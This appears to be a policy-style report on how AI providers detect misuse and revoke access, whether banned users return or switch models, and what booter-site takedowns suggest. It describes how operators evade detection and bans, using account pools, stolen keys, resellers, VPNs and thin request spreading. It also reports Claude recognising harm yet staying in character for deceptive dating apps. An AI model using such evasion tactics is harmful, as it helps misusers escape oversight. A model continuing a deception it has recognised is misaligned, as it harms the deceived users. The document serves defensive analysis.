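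Secrecy matters most when few targets have protection. Clarke and Weisburd proposed fitting trackers to a random sample of cars in high-crime areas, with only the police knowing which. They noted that owners who pay for a tracker want to advertise it, which helps thieves find cars without one. But the deterrent effect of uncertainty can fade, as it did in some crackdowns on drunk driving once drivers learned that the risk of being caught was smaller than they had thought.

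### A model of returning, switching and stopping

A banned AI user knows at once that the account has stopped working, and can then return to the same service, switch to a substitute or stop. The model below compares these three options using invented numbers. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

Let access to a hosted model be worth v a day to the user. The provider cuts off each account after t days, and a new one costs c and takes d days to get. One round of re-entry therefore lasts t + d days, brings in vt and costs c, so returning yields

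(vt − c) ÷ (t + d) a day.

A substitute, such as an open-weight model, yields sv − k a day, where s is its quality relative to the hosted model and k is its daily cost. Stopping yields 0. The user chooses the option that yields the most.

Suppose access is worth 100 a day to a user. If accounts last 20 days, and a new one costs 50 and takes a day to get, returning after each ban yields (2,000 − 50) ÷ 21, or about 93 a day, so the bans do little to deter the user. If the provider instead cuts accounts off after one day and a new one costs 150, returning yields (100 − 150) ÷ 2 = −25 a day, so a user with no alternative gives up. A user who can get a substitute that is 60% as good and costs 10 a day switches to it, because it yields 50 a day.

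The next table shows what happens as the provider gets faster, with the price of a new account back at 50. The last column gives the remaining harm as a share of the harm the user would do with uninterrupted access, assuming that harm is proportional to model quality and days of use.

| Days before cut-off | Returning yields | Substitute yields | Best choice | Harm that continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
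| 20 | 93 | 50 | Return | 95% |
| 5 | 75 | 50 | Return | 83% |
| 3 | 63 | 50 | Return | 75% |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | Switch | 60% |
| ½ | 0 | 50 | Switch | 60% |

When accounts last two days, returning and switching are equally good for the user. If accounts last less than that, catching the user sooner only slightly reduces the harm done before the first ban, because the user then leaves for the substitute. The provider would see this user's misuse disappear from its own service, although 60% of the harm continued elsewhere. Criminologists have the same problem when offenders move to a place that shares no data.

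Making new accounts more expensive has a similar limit. At a price of 150, the user switches to the substitute once accounts last less than four days, rather than less than two, but the harm still does not fall below 60%. Only a worse or more expensive substitute would reduce the harm further. For example, if the substitute cost more than 60 a day to run, this user would stop altogether once returning was no longer profitable.

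The same bans affect casual users differently. Suppose accounts last four days and a new one costs 50. The user who values access at 100 a day returns and makes 70 a day. Someone who values it at 10 a day would lose 2 a day by returning and 4 a day with the substitute, so they give up. Bans could therefore keep most users from coming back and still fail to stop the ones who wanted access most.

The model also assumes that users know all these numbers and act on them at once. But people don't know how long their next account will last, and learning to use a substitute takes time. If they prefer what is familiar, as offenders generally do, they will keep returning for longer than the model predicts.

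The example so far assumes that a substitute 60% as good does 60% of the harm. That may be roughly right for spam, where worse messages fool fewer people, but other harms need a minimum capability. Suppose a task is impossible with any model less than 80% as good as the hosted one. The substitute is then useless for it, and a determined user keeps returning until accounts last less than half a day. Faster detection therefore helps over a wider range of account lifetimes than it does against the spammer. Cutting the life of an account from two days to half a day reduces the share of time the user has access from two-thirds to one-third.

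But a user who can carry work over from one account to the next may still finish the task. If each account lasts two days, a project that needs ten days of access takes 14, because the user spends a day replacing each of four accounts. If finishing the project once is enough to do the damage, the bans have delayed it by four days and cost the user 200.

Improvements in the substitute also affect the two kinds of harm differently. If its quality rises from 60% to 80%, forcing a spammer to switch to it prevents 20% of the harm instead of 40%. For the task that needs at least 80% quality, the same improvement removes the whole benefit of disablement, because the substitute can now do the job.

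## How is access to a hosted AI model revoked?

A provider's software blocks suspicious requests as they arrive, and its staff investigate the worst of them and decide whether to cut off an API key, an account, an organisation or a country. Detecting misuse is the hardest part, because many harmful requests look ordinary and the provider does not store every customer's conversations. If the provider takes three weeks to catch a user, a ban cannot undo the help the user got in that time.

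### From a signal to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using blocklists, other AI models and classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. When these systems flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the user's past activity, because a message that seems harmless alone can look different in context. If the reviewer finds a serious breach, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. Some cases begin with a report from another user or someone outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

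Software alone would raise too many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is misusing the model, and that a classifier flags 5% of that user's requests and 1% of everyone else's. Only 0.5% of flagged requests would then come from misusers. Over 200 requests, a misuser would average about ten flags and an ordinary user about two. If the provider reviews every account with eight or more, it catches 79% of the misusers and 0.1% of the others, and 44% of the reviewed accounts belong to misusers. That is enough to justify a human review but not an automatic ban. Real figures would probably be worse, because the everyday work of a virologist or a security researcher repeatedly triggers the classifier.

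Providers try to link accounts because a misuser could spread the 200 requests over ten of them. Each account would then get about one flag, and none would stand out.

In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military institute. The request turned out to come from the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude and served dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, and informed governments and other AI companies.

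Attribution, or working out who is behind an account, relies on small clues. OpenAI banned accounts whose users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy but typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China and were most active during mainland office hours. A worker at a scam centre in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. In another case, the users' vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. To ban accounts, a provider only needs to link them to each other, which is easier than identifying the people who run them.

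Identifying the organisation behind an account is important when that organisation can use thousands of accounts. Proxy services, for example, use large pools of fake accounts to sell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic uses metadata (information about the traffic rather than its content) and irregular activity to trace these accounts to a particular organisation. It then acts against everything it has linked to that organisation, rather than banning accounts one at a time, because the operator can replace a banned account.

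This approach lets the offender keep using the account during an investigation, and Anthropic does not say how long its investigations last. Shared networks also make the evidence harder to interpret. Some accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company Alibaba had carried requests from two of its competitors, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### The levels of action

| Action | What stops | Who else it can affect |
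|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One answer | Nobody |
| Cancel a key | All software that uses the key | The key's rightful owner, until they replace it |
| Ban an account | One user's access | Anyone who shares the login |
| Ban an organisation | Access for everyone in it | Colleagues, and customers of its products |
| Require proof of identity | Access, unless the user passes | People without an accepted document |
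| Exclude a country | Access from there, and for some firms abroad | Everyone there who has done nothing wrong |

Blocking a request does not revoke access, because the user can send another. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and release it only if they find no problem. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check does not mean that the user has broken a rule. After repeated risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything the account sends, whatever the subject. In the June 2026 version of these rules, risky use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could also trigger the checks in ChatGPT.

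Blocks can still limit a determined user. Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The company is judging its own product, but its estimate fits what those models could do. Because the weaker models were also Anthropic's, the company could still monitor how the researcher used them.

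When a key is stolen, cancelling just the key is appropriate, because the customer has done nothing wrong. In one case, criminals who had broken into a company's software suppliers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer can often tell more easily than the provider that such traffic isn't its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, describes a monitoring system that sends signs of stolen credentials straight to the customer.

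Banning one person is harder when that person uses the model through another company's app, because the provider's customer is that company. OpenAI therefore asks such companies to attach a safety identifier, a fixed code for each user, to every request. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules on biology or chemistry, it blocks that user's code completely, and it currently cannot unblock it. The company must then prevent the user from opening a new account.

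When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests about biology, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes milder rules for cybersecurity. Access stops for a limited period, with seven days mentioned, and customers can appeal to regain it sooner. If the company has supplied user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one user after warnings and a human review. Otherwise it may suspend all the company's users, which encourages companies to supply the identifiers even though they are optional.

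Some organisations exist to misuse the model, so banning the whole organisation doesn't cut off innocent colleagues. Anthropic banned a Chinese studio that ran a network of deceptive dating apps, along with the studio's disposable organisations and the accounts its employees held directly.

A demand for proof of identity is a conditional ban. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide identification before using some models through its API, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations also for their legal name, address and registration number. When it detects signs of resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, it can require this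 proof and ban accounts that fail verification. Proof of identity doesn't reveal what a user intends, but it makes a new account harder to get and gives the provider a name to recognise later.

Providers also exclude whole countries. Anthropic extended its regional ban in September 2025 because companies in China had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The ban now covers any firm more than 50% owned by companies from excluded regions, wherever the firm operates, RTÉ reported.

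A rule about which countries a model can be used from also lets a provider ban people whose requests it can't fault. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The biological classifier let most of their requests through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region. A ban based on the content alone would have been much harder to justify.

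A government can force a far wider cut-off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

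Anthropic did not explain why it could not cut off only foreigners, but a provider can estimate a customer's location more easily than it can learn their nationality. Two weeks later the department let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to the public after 18 days, though it was unclear how Anthropic had met the concern about foreign nationals.

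### What providers cannot see

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Banks and hospitals want this because they handle confidential records. Automated classifiers still check each request. Anthropic keeps the classifier results for these customers, and OpenAI still applies its thresholds to them, so a provider can count flagged requests. But its reviewers cannot read the flagged conversations, and its software cannot search past requests for a pattern when each one looked innocent.

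The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After the bans of May 2026, its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most powerful models be stored for 30 days, both on its own service and on the cloud platforms that resell them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that a classifier can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers may open them only in cases such as an automated flag. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its customers had to agree to share data with the model's maker before they could use Fable 5.

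Many regulated companies could not accept those terms, so Anthropic compromised with the September system. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of them, and any flags go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. OpenAI had kept zero retention, and in August it previewed another solution in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software also looks for patterns across requests, but OpenAI itself receives a signal with the type and severity of the activity, without the text.

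Which design works better depends on who is misusing the model. Sending flags to the customer works well when somebody has stolen the customer's key or an employee is misbehaving, but badly when the customer is responsible. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores a flag. OpenAI can act against the customer on the basis of its signal, but its staff must then judge the case without reading the evidence, unless the customer chooses to share it.

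Resellers create a similar blind spot even when the provider stores everything. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to write a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic could see the messages, but it had to work out which ones came from the same person before it could interpret any patterns in them.

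The content of individual requests often doesn't help identify misuse either. One user, who sought equipment for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls, asked Claude for price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all of which are routine office work. Anthropic acted on the requests as a whole, which included briefings that openly described the aim of evading the controls.

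Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating apps used more than 4,700 AI characters to talk to at least 25,000 people, while advertising their service as fully human. The apps were harder to spot because the operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside a conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

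### Checking the person instead of the request

Trusted-access schemes give sensitive capabilities only to users the provider has vetted. The case for them is strongest when a request doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer repairing a product or from a thief with a stolen copy. A provider that treats all users alike would either obstruct the people who defend computer systems or help attackers.

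OpenAI started its scheme as a pilot in February 2026. Two months later it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Applicants prove their identity and describe their professional use. The scheme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and admission to Blue does not give access to Red's specialist models. Each approval applies only to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product, so a user cannot carry it over to other work.

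Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, especially on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to selected customers. After the toxin cases, Anthropic concluded that classifiers could not separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer it.

These schemes resemble an engine immobiliser more than a ban. Access is off until the user proves a right to it, so protection does not depend on anyone noticing misuse. Car thieves responded to immobilisers by stealing keys, and a vetted account would be just as tempting to steal. OpenAI now requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. Its help page gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, while Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed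 passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the date as 1 September. Members who miss the deadline lose the sensitive capabilities but keep ordinary access, so revocation affects them much less than a ban would.

There is a little evidence that vetting works. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic detected covert distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers) by seven Chinese AI developers. All of it targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos. However, Mythos has far fewer users, and a careful attempt through an approved customer would be harder to notice. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks will probably not prevent all misuse. Vetting confirms who someone is and where they work, but an approved user can still become dishonest later.

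### Why a bank card is a closer comparison than a phone

An activation lock makes a stolen phone less valuable, but a ban cannot do the same to a model's answers, because the user keeps them. If Anthropic had banned the person who wrote the poxvirus application the next day, that person would still have had it. Some proxy services even save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI developers as training material. Blocking the request is the only measure that stops the user from getting the answer.

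A stolen phone also has an owner who notices the loss, usually within minutes, and reports it, so nobody has to judge the thief's intent. The people who paid to chat with invented characters did not know that Claude was writing the messages, so they could hardly have complained to Anthropic. The provider of a hosted model has to find the misuse itself and then judge, mostly from text, whether the user intends harm. Stolen API keys are the exception, because the key's owner can report the theft.

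A bank card works more like an AI account. The bank watches for payments that don't fit the customer's habits, and it can decline one payment, cancel the card or close the account. None of these steps recovers goods that a thief has already bought. The bank also needs to respond differently to a thief using a stolen card than to a customer committing fraud. Anthropic's alerts about stolen credentials serve the same purpose as a text the bank sends to check whether the customer made a payment.

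A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but an AI provider cannot take back an answer. Banks also bear much of the cost of card fraud, whereas most of the harm from a misused AI account falls on other people, such as scam victims. As Farrell argued of the phone industry, companies act faster against losses they bear themselves. AI providers lose directly when rivals distil their models or criminals open accounts with stolen cards, so they have a commercial reason to pursue those cases but not scams.

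## Do banned users come back?

Determined users often return after a ban, sometimes within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have described operators who did so, but these cases do not show what share of banned users return. The closest measurements come from police action against websites that sell online attacks. Closing these sites, or the places that advertised them, cut attacks by between 13% and 43%, depending on the operation and the data, and the effect wore off within about three months.

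### Operators who returned

In 2026 people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had measured, collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's Qwen models. By Anthropic's count, Claude answered over 151 million of their requests from May to July. They used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the other.

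That is about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. The ban did not end the campaign, but it is harder to tell how much it set Alibaba back, because Anthropic does not give the traffic before and after. If the operators already had the second pool in reserve, they lost hardly any time.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, spread its traffic more thinly. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. Between May and July Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

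Anthropic had caught Moonshot before. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three appear again in Anthropic's September report. DeepSeek alone sent over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about three-quarters of the February total for all three companies. MiniMax had set up its own access-reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it.

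Anthropic improved its detection of distillation during the year, which could explain part of the increase. But public exposure evidently did not keep the three companies away. OpenAI had a similar experience. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

Smaller operators return too. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that wrote propaganda for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operators returned the following year. They generated far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it mainly for text, including scripts for short videos that they made with other companies' tools. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign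 disinformation, also noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta wrote about it.

The exposure therefore seems to have changed what the operators did without stopping them. They still reached few people. By August 2025 their main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. A YouTube channel did better, getting about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had spread the videos further.

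According to OpenAI, scam centres also very often respond to disruption by trying to start again, with some changes to avoid detection. One network, probably based in Cambodia, lured people into WhatsApp investment groups. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports.

The more an account holds that its user can't copy, the more a ban hurts. A scammer who loses a WhatsApp group loses contact with the victims in it and has to win them back, while one who loses a ChatGPT account keeps the translations and scripts ChatGPT produced.

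### Getting in from an excluded country

OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but people there reach them through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI found that the two groups that used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology both got in this way. One was probably a social media team at a private company that worked for provincial governments. The team treated bans as routine on other platforms too, and its report about Facebook recommended keeping backup accounts.

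OpenAI's 2025 report adds the case of a user who may have been in China and wanted promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. The tool was supposedly for a government client. The report also covers a group of Korean-speaking users who were developing malicious software. OpenAI blocks North Korea, and the group's working hours and interests were consistent with what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but the company could not confirm where the users were.

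Most people who get around a country ban may have harmless reasons. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military or other harmful uses. Nobody knows how many people in the same countries gave up after being blocked from opening an account. A VPN is cheap, so a country ban probably stops mostly people who didn't want access very much.

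### Borrowing someone else's access

A banned user does not need a new account if they can use another customer's. In the two longest cases Anthropic describes, criminals used stolen API keys for about three weeks and the French-speaking activist did so for a month. Anthropic does not say that either had lost an account first.

The three-week case involved associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. They used one company's key to break into a French retail chain and continue an attack on a non-profit. The activist had several stolen keys and switched between them, so cancelling one would not have ended the campaign. Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had attacked hotel-booking sites, took keys from a company that supplied AI services and switched to using them for his own attacks. He then attacked about thirty AI companies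 in four days, trying but failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

Stolen keys stay usable much longer than stolen phones because the thief copies the key and the owner still has it. The owner's software keeps working, and the only sign of the theft is extra use on the account, which the owner pays for.

Cancelling stolen credentials does not always stop the misuse. Anthropic describes one scheme that tricked people into installing software that collected their AI logins. If a victim reset a login, the software collected the new one, so the victim had to remove the software first.

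### How resellers lower the cost of returning

A market has grown up around this access. Some customers accidentally expose their keys, for instance by publishing code that contains them. Criminals collect these keys, steal others, and sell them to brokers. The brokers supply resellers, who replace each key when it stops working. Other resellers are the proxy services described earlier, which open fake accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Their customers never deal with Anthropic, and may not notice when it bans an account because the reseller moves them to another one.

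A reseller lowers both the cost of a new account, c, and the wait for one, d, in the earlier formula for the gain from returning, (vt − c) ÷ (t + d). It can open accounts in bulk, share the cost of each among several customers and keep spares ready.

The invented user from before values access at 100 a day and could switch to a substitute worth 50 a day. For each new account, they pay 50 and wait a day on their own, or pay 10 and wait about an hour (0.05 of a day) through a reseller.

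| Days before cut-off | Returning alone yields | Returning through a reseller yields |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 97 |
| 2 | 50 | 93 |
| 1 | 25 | 86 |
| ½ | 0 | 73 |
| ¼ | −20 | 50 |

To make a user who works alone leave for the substitute, the provider has to cut accounts off within two days. For a reseller's customer, the limit is six hours. If accounts last one day, the user who works alone switches to the substitute and 60% of the harm continues, while the reseller's customer stays and has access 95% of the time.

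Raising the price of an account would add little to the largest operators' costs. If each of Alibaba's accounts cost $50 to set up, another invented figure, replacing 5,000 of them would cost $250,000, or about a sixth of a cent per exchange over 151 million exchanges. Even at $500 an account, it would be under two cents per exchange.

Buying from a reseller is risky, however. Anthropic found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold cheap access to Claude but passed their customers' requests to a different model. Their software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. If half the access on sale were fake and worthless to the buyer, the user in the example would value a day of it at only 50, and returning through a reseller would always be worse than using the substitute. Distrust of resellers could therefore reduce re-entry even when bans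 don't, but nobody has published figures on how common such frauds are.

A reseller's size can also work against it. Many customers share its accounts, so a provider that traces the whole network, as Anthropic tries to do, can cut off all those customers at once. But this approach has limits. In the Alibaba case, another network was ready to take the traffic.

### What the published cases leave out

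Providers can report only the banned users they detect returning. The Tumbler Ridge killer's second account was discovered only after the attack, and a returning user who attracts less attention would probably never be counted.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's October 2025 report labels only one of its seven case studies, Stop News, as a repeat offender. By then, OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Neither one in seven nor one in 40 measures how often banned users return, because OpenAI chose the cases for what other companies and the public could learn from them.

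A provider's list of users caught returning leaves out those who gave up. Suppose it bans 1,000 users and catches 50 of those who return. The bans worked far better if 100 returned than if 500 did, but the provider has 50 names either way.

Some users return to the same kind of misuse at another company, where the provider that banned them can't see it. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted a propaganda operation that it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed an operation using Claude. OpenAI was able to link the two operations to the same people only because Anthropic had published its findings.

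To estimate how many returning users it misses, a provider could use a method that ecologists developed for counting fish. Suppose one detection system, based on payment details, finds 120 returned users. Another, based on what people write, finds 80, and 40 users appear on both lists. The second system caught 40 of the first system's 120, or one in three, which suggests that its 80 users are a third of the total, which would be about 240. The two lists contain 160 different users, so about 80 would still be undetected. This assumes that the two systems miss users independently. Careful users probably evade both, so the true number would be higher.

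Even a good estimate of how many banned users return would not show how much harm the bans prevented. That requires a count of the harm itself, wherever it takes place, which researchers have for one kind of online crime.

### Closing websites that sell attacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are thought to be teenagers, who use the attacks to, for example, knock opponents out of online games. A booter is a hosted service, like ChatGPT. When police seize its web address, the operator can reopen at a new one (re-entry), and the customers can go to a competitor (substitution).

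Researchers can count the attacks without the booters' help by running decoy computers, called honeypots, that look like the badly configured machines attackers use to amplify their traffic. A honeypot records each attack that tries to use it, whichever website sold the attack. Most booters also publish running totals of their attacks to impress customers. Nobody has a comparable count of AI misuse across all providers.

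Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used honeypot records to study police action from June 2016 to April 2019. They modelled weekly attacks from long-term growth and the time of year, including school holidays, when attacks rise. They then looked for periods in which attacks stayed well below the model's prediction.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
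| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of Mirai, a large attack network (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

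Collier and colleagues first found the falls in the data, then matched them to events. There were about a dozen notable arrests, closures and court cases in those three years, so some matches could be coincidences, and the researchers do not claim to have proved cause. They do not think court cases consistently reduce attacks. The Mirai sentencing has the largest figure in the table, but other events happened around the same time, and the sentencing's effect varied greatly between countries.

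The evidence on closures is stronger because the differences between countries have a plausible explanation. After police closed Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers think the booters' users were taking revenge.

The December 2018 operation also closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the business. Attacks started to grow again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), by Kopp and colleagues, examined the same operation using traffic from internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. It too found only a temporary reduction, and reported that one booter soon reopened at a new address.

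Police tried again on a larger scale four years later, in December 2022, when the FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. In May 2023 it seized 11 more, nine of them used by booters that had returned after the earlier seizures. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, who wrote *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), helped the police choose the targets and logged the traffic to the seized addresses, which let them follow the operators, their customers and the attacks.

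Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, typically within two days. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the least committed operators. The 23 who did not return after the December seizures were presumably among them, which left a more determined group in May.

The booters that returned did not recover their old business. Vu and colleagues estimate that visits to the new web addresses were 80% to 90% below the old level, though their daily figures (about 5,000 visits, against 20,000 to 25,000 before) give a fall of 75% to 80%. Some customers had nowhere obvious to look, because search engines had removed many booters and a popular directory of them had shut down. But about a quarter of the IP addresses that visited a seized site visited at least one other, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

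Attack numbers recovered within about six weeks of the December seizures, even though the booters that returned had lost most of their visitors. Their customers may have switched to new booters or found other ways to attack. Attacks did not clearly fall after the May seizures.

Vu and colleagues put the December fall at 20% to 40%. Their statistical model uses logarithms, as the Dutch study of immobilisers did, and converting its estimates to percentages gives a wider range. They also used the model to estimate the change around Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing.

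| Source of attack counts | After the seizures, December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, a security company (attack type typical of booters) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9%, not significant |

In three of the four sources, attacks fell almost as much as after the seizures, or slightly more, a year earlier without any police action. Only AmpPot shows a clear difference. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound that includes any ordinary Christmas dip. They argue that the seizures still had an effect, because all four sources show a significant fall in December 2022 and Netscout's count reached its lowest level then. The effect was certainly short and probably smaller than the headline figure.

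### From attack websites to AI accounts

The police acted against sellers, while an AI provider usually bans a customer, so the closest AI counterpart to a booter is a reseller of access. A booter that returned lost most of its customers because they had to find its new address. When Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, the reseller keeps its website and customers and only needs to buy more accounts. Taking down the reseller's website would do more damage, but Anthropic cannot do that alone. Even then, the booter studies suggest that the customers would soon find another supplier.

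Closing the places where buyers find sellers may work better. Collier and colleagues found the longest effect after HackForums closed the section where booters advertised and users compared them. This is only one case, and the police were also acting against booters at the time. But a directory is harder to replace than a web address, because it is useful only once many buyers and sellers have gathered there.

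Booter customers were probably easier to discourage than the operators in Anthropic's cases. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through services that hide the user's location, according to Vu and colleagues, and many booter users wrongly believe their attacks are legal. Companies copying a rival's model, or propagandists working for a government, already know they are breaking the provider's rules and have money to spend on getting back in. The six-week recovery time for booters is therefore a poor guide to how long such operators would stay away after a ban, and Alibaba's quick move to other accounts suggests a much shorter time.

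British police also tried to reach people before they became customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search adverts aimed at young people in Britain who looked for booters, warning them that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not appear. Attacks on both countries had been increasing steadily in 2017. While the adverts ran, attacks on Britain stopped increasing and attacks on the United States increased faster. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

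In 2022 the agency set up fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. It wanted customers to distrust real booters too. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within about a week of its peak. Posts on HackForums later warned people to stay away from booters because any one might be a police trap.

Warnings like these can discourage people who have never opened an account and so cannot be banned. But their effect also fades. Attacks on Britain began to rise again a couple of months after the search adverts stopped. Police in other European countries tried similar adverts, with mixed results.

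## When does switching to another model defeat revocation?

Switching defeats revocation when the substitute does the same job. Free models can already write spam, translate scam messages and draft propaganda, so revoking access to a hosted model does little to prevent these uses. It does more to hinder difficult hacking, because the best open-weight models still fail at tasks that the leading hosted ones often complete. In the second half of 2026, open-weight models trailed the best public hosted models by about three months in general ability and by four to seven months in hacking.

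### Users who switched

Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM family of open-weight models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it wanted to train the model on how leading American models solve hacking problems. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice puzzles and tried them on Fable, which has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. Anthropic reports that the safeguards spoiled the results and that Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

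Zhipu switched from Fable to other models because its requests were blocked, not because it lost accounts, but its response resembles that of the Dutch thieves who turned to older cars without immobilisers. Anthropic could deal with part of the problem itself because one of those models, Opus 4.6, runs on Anthropic's servers, but it has no control over the other company's model.

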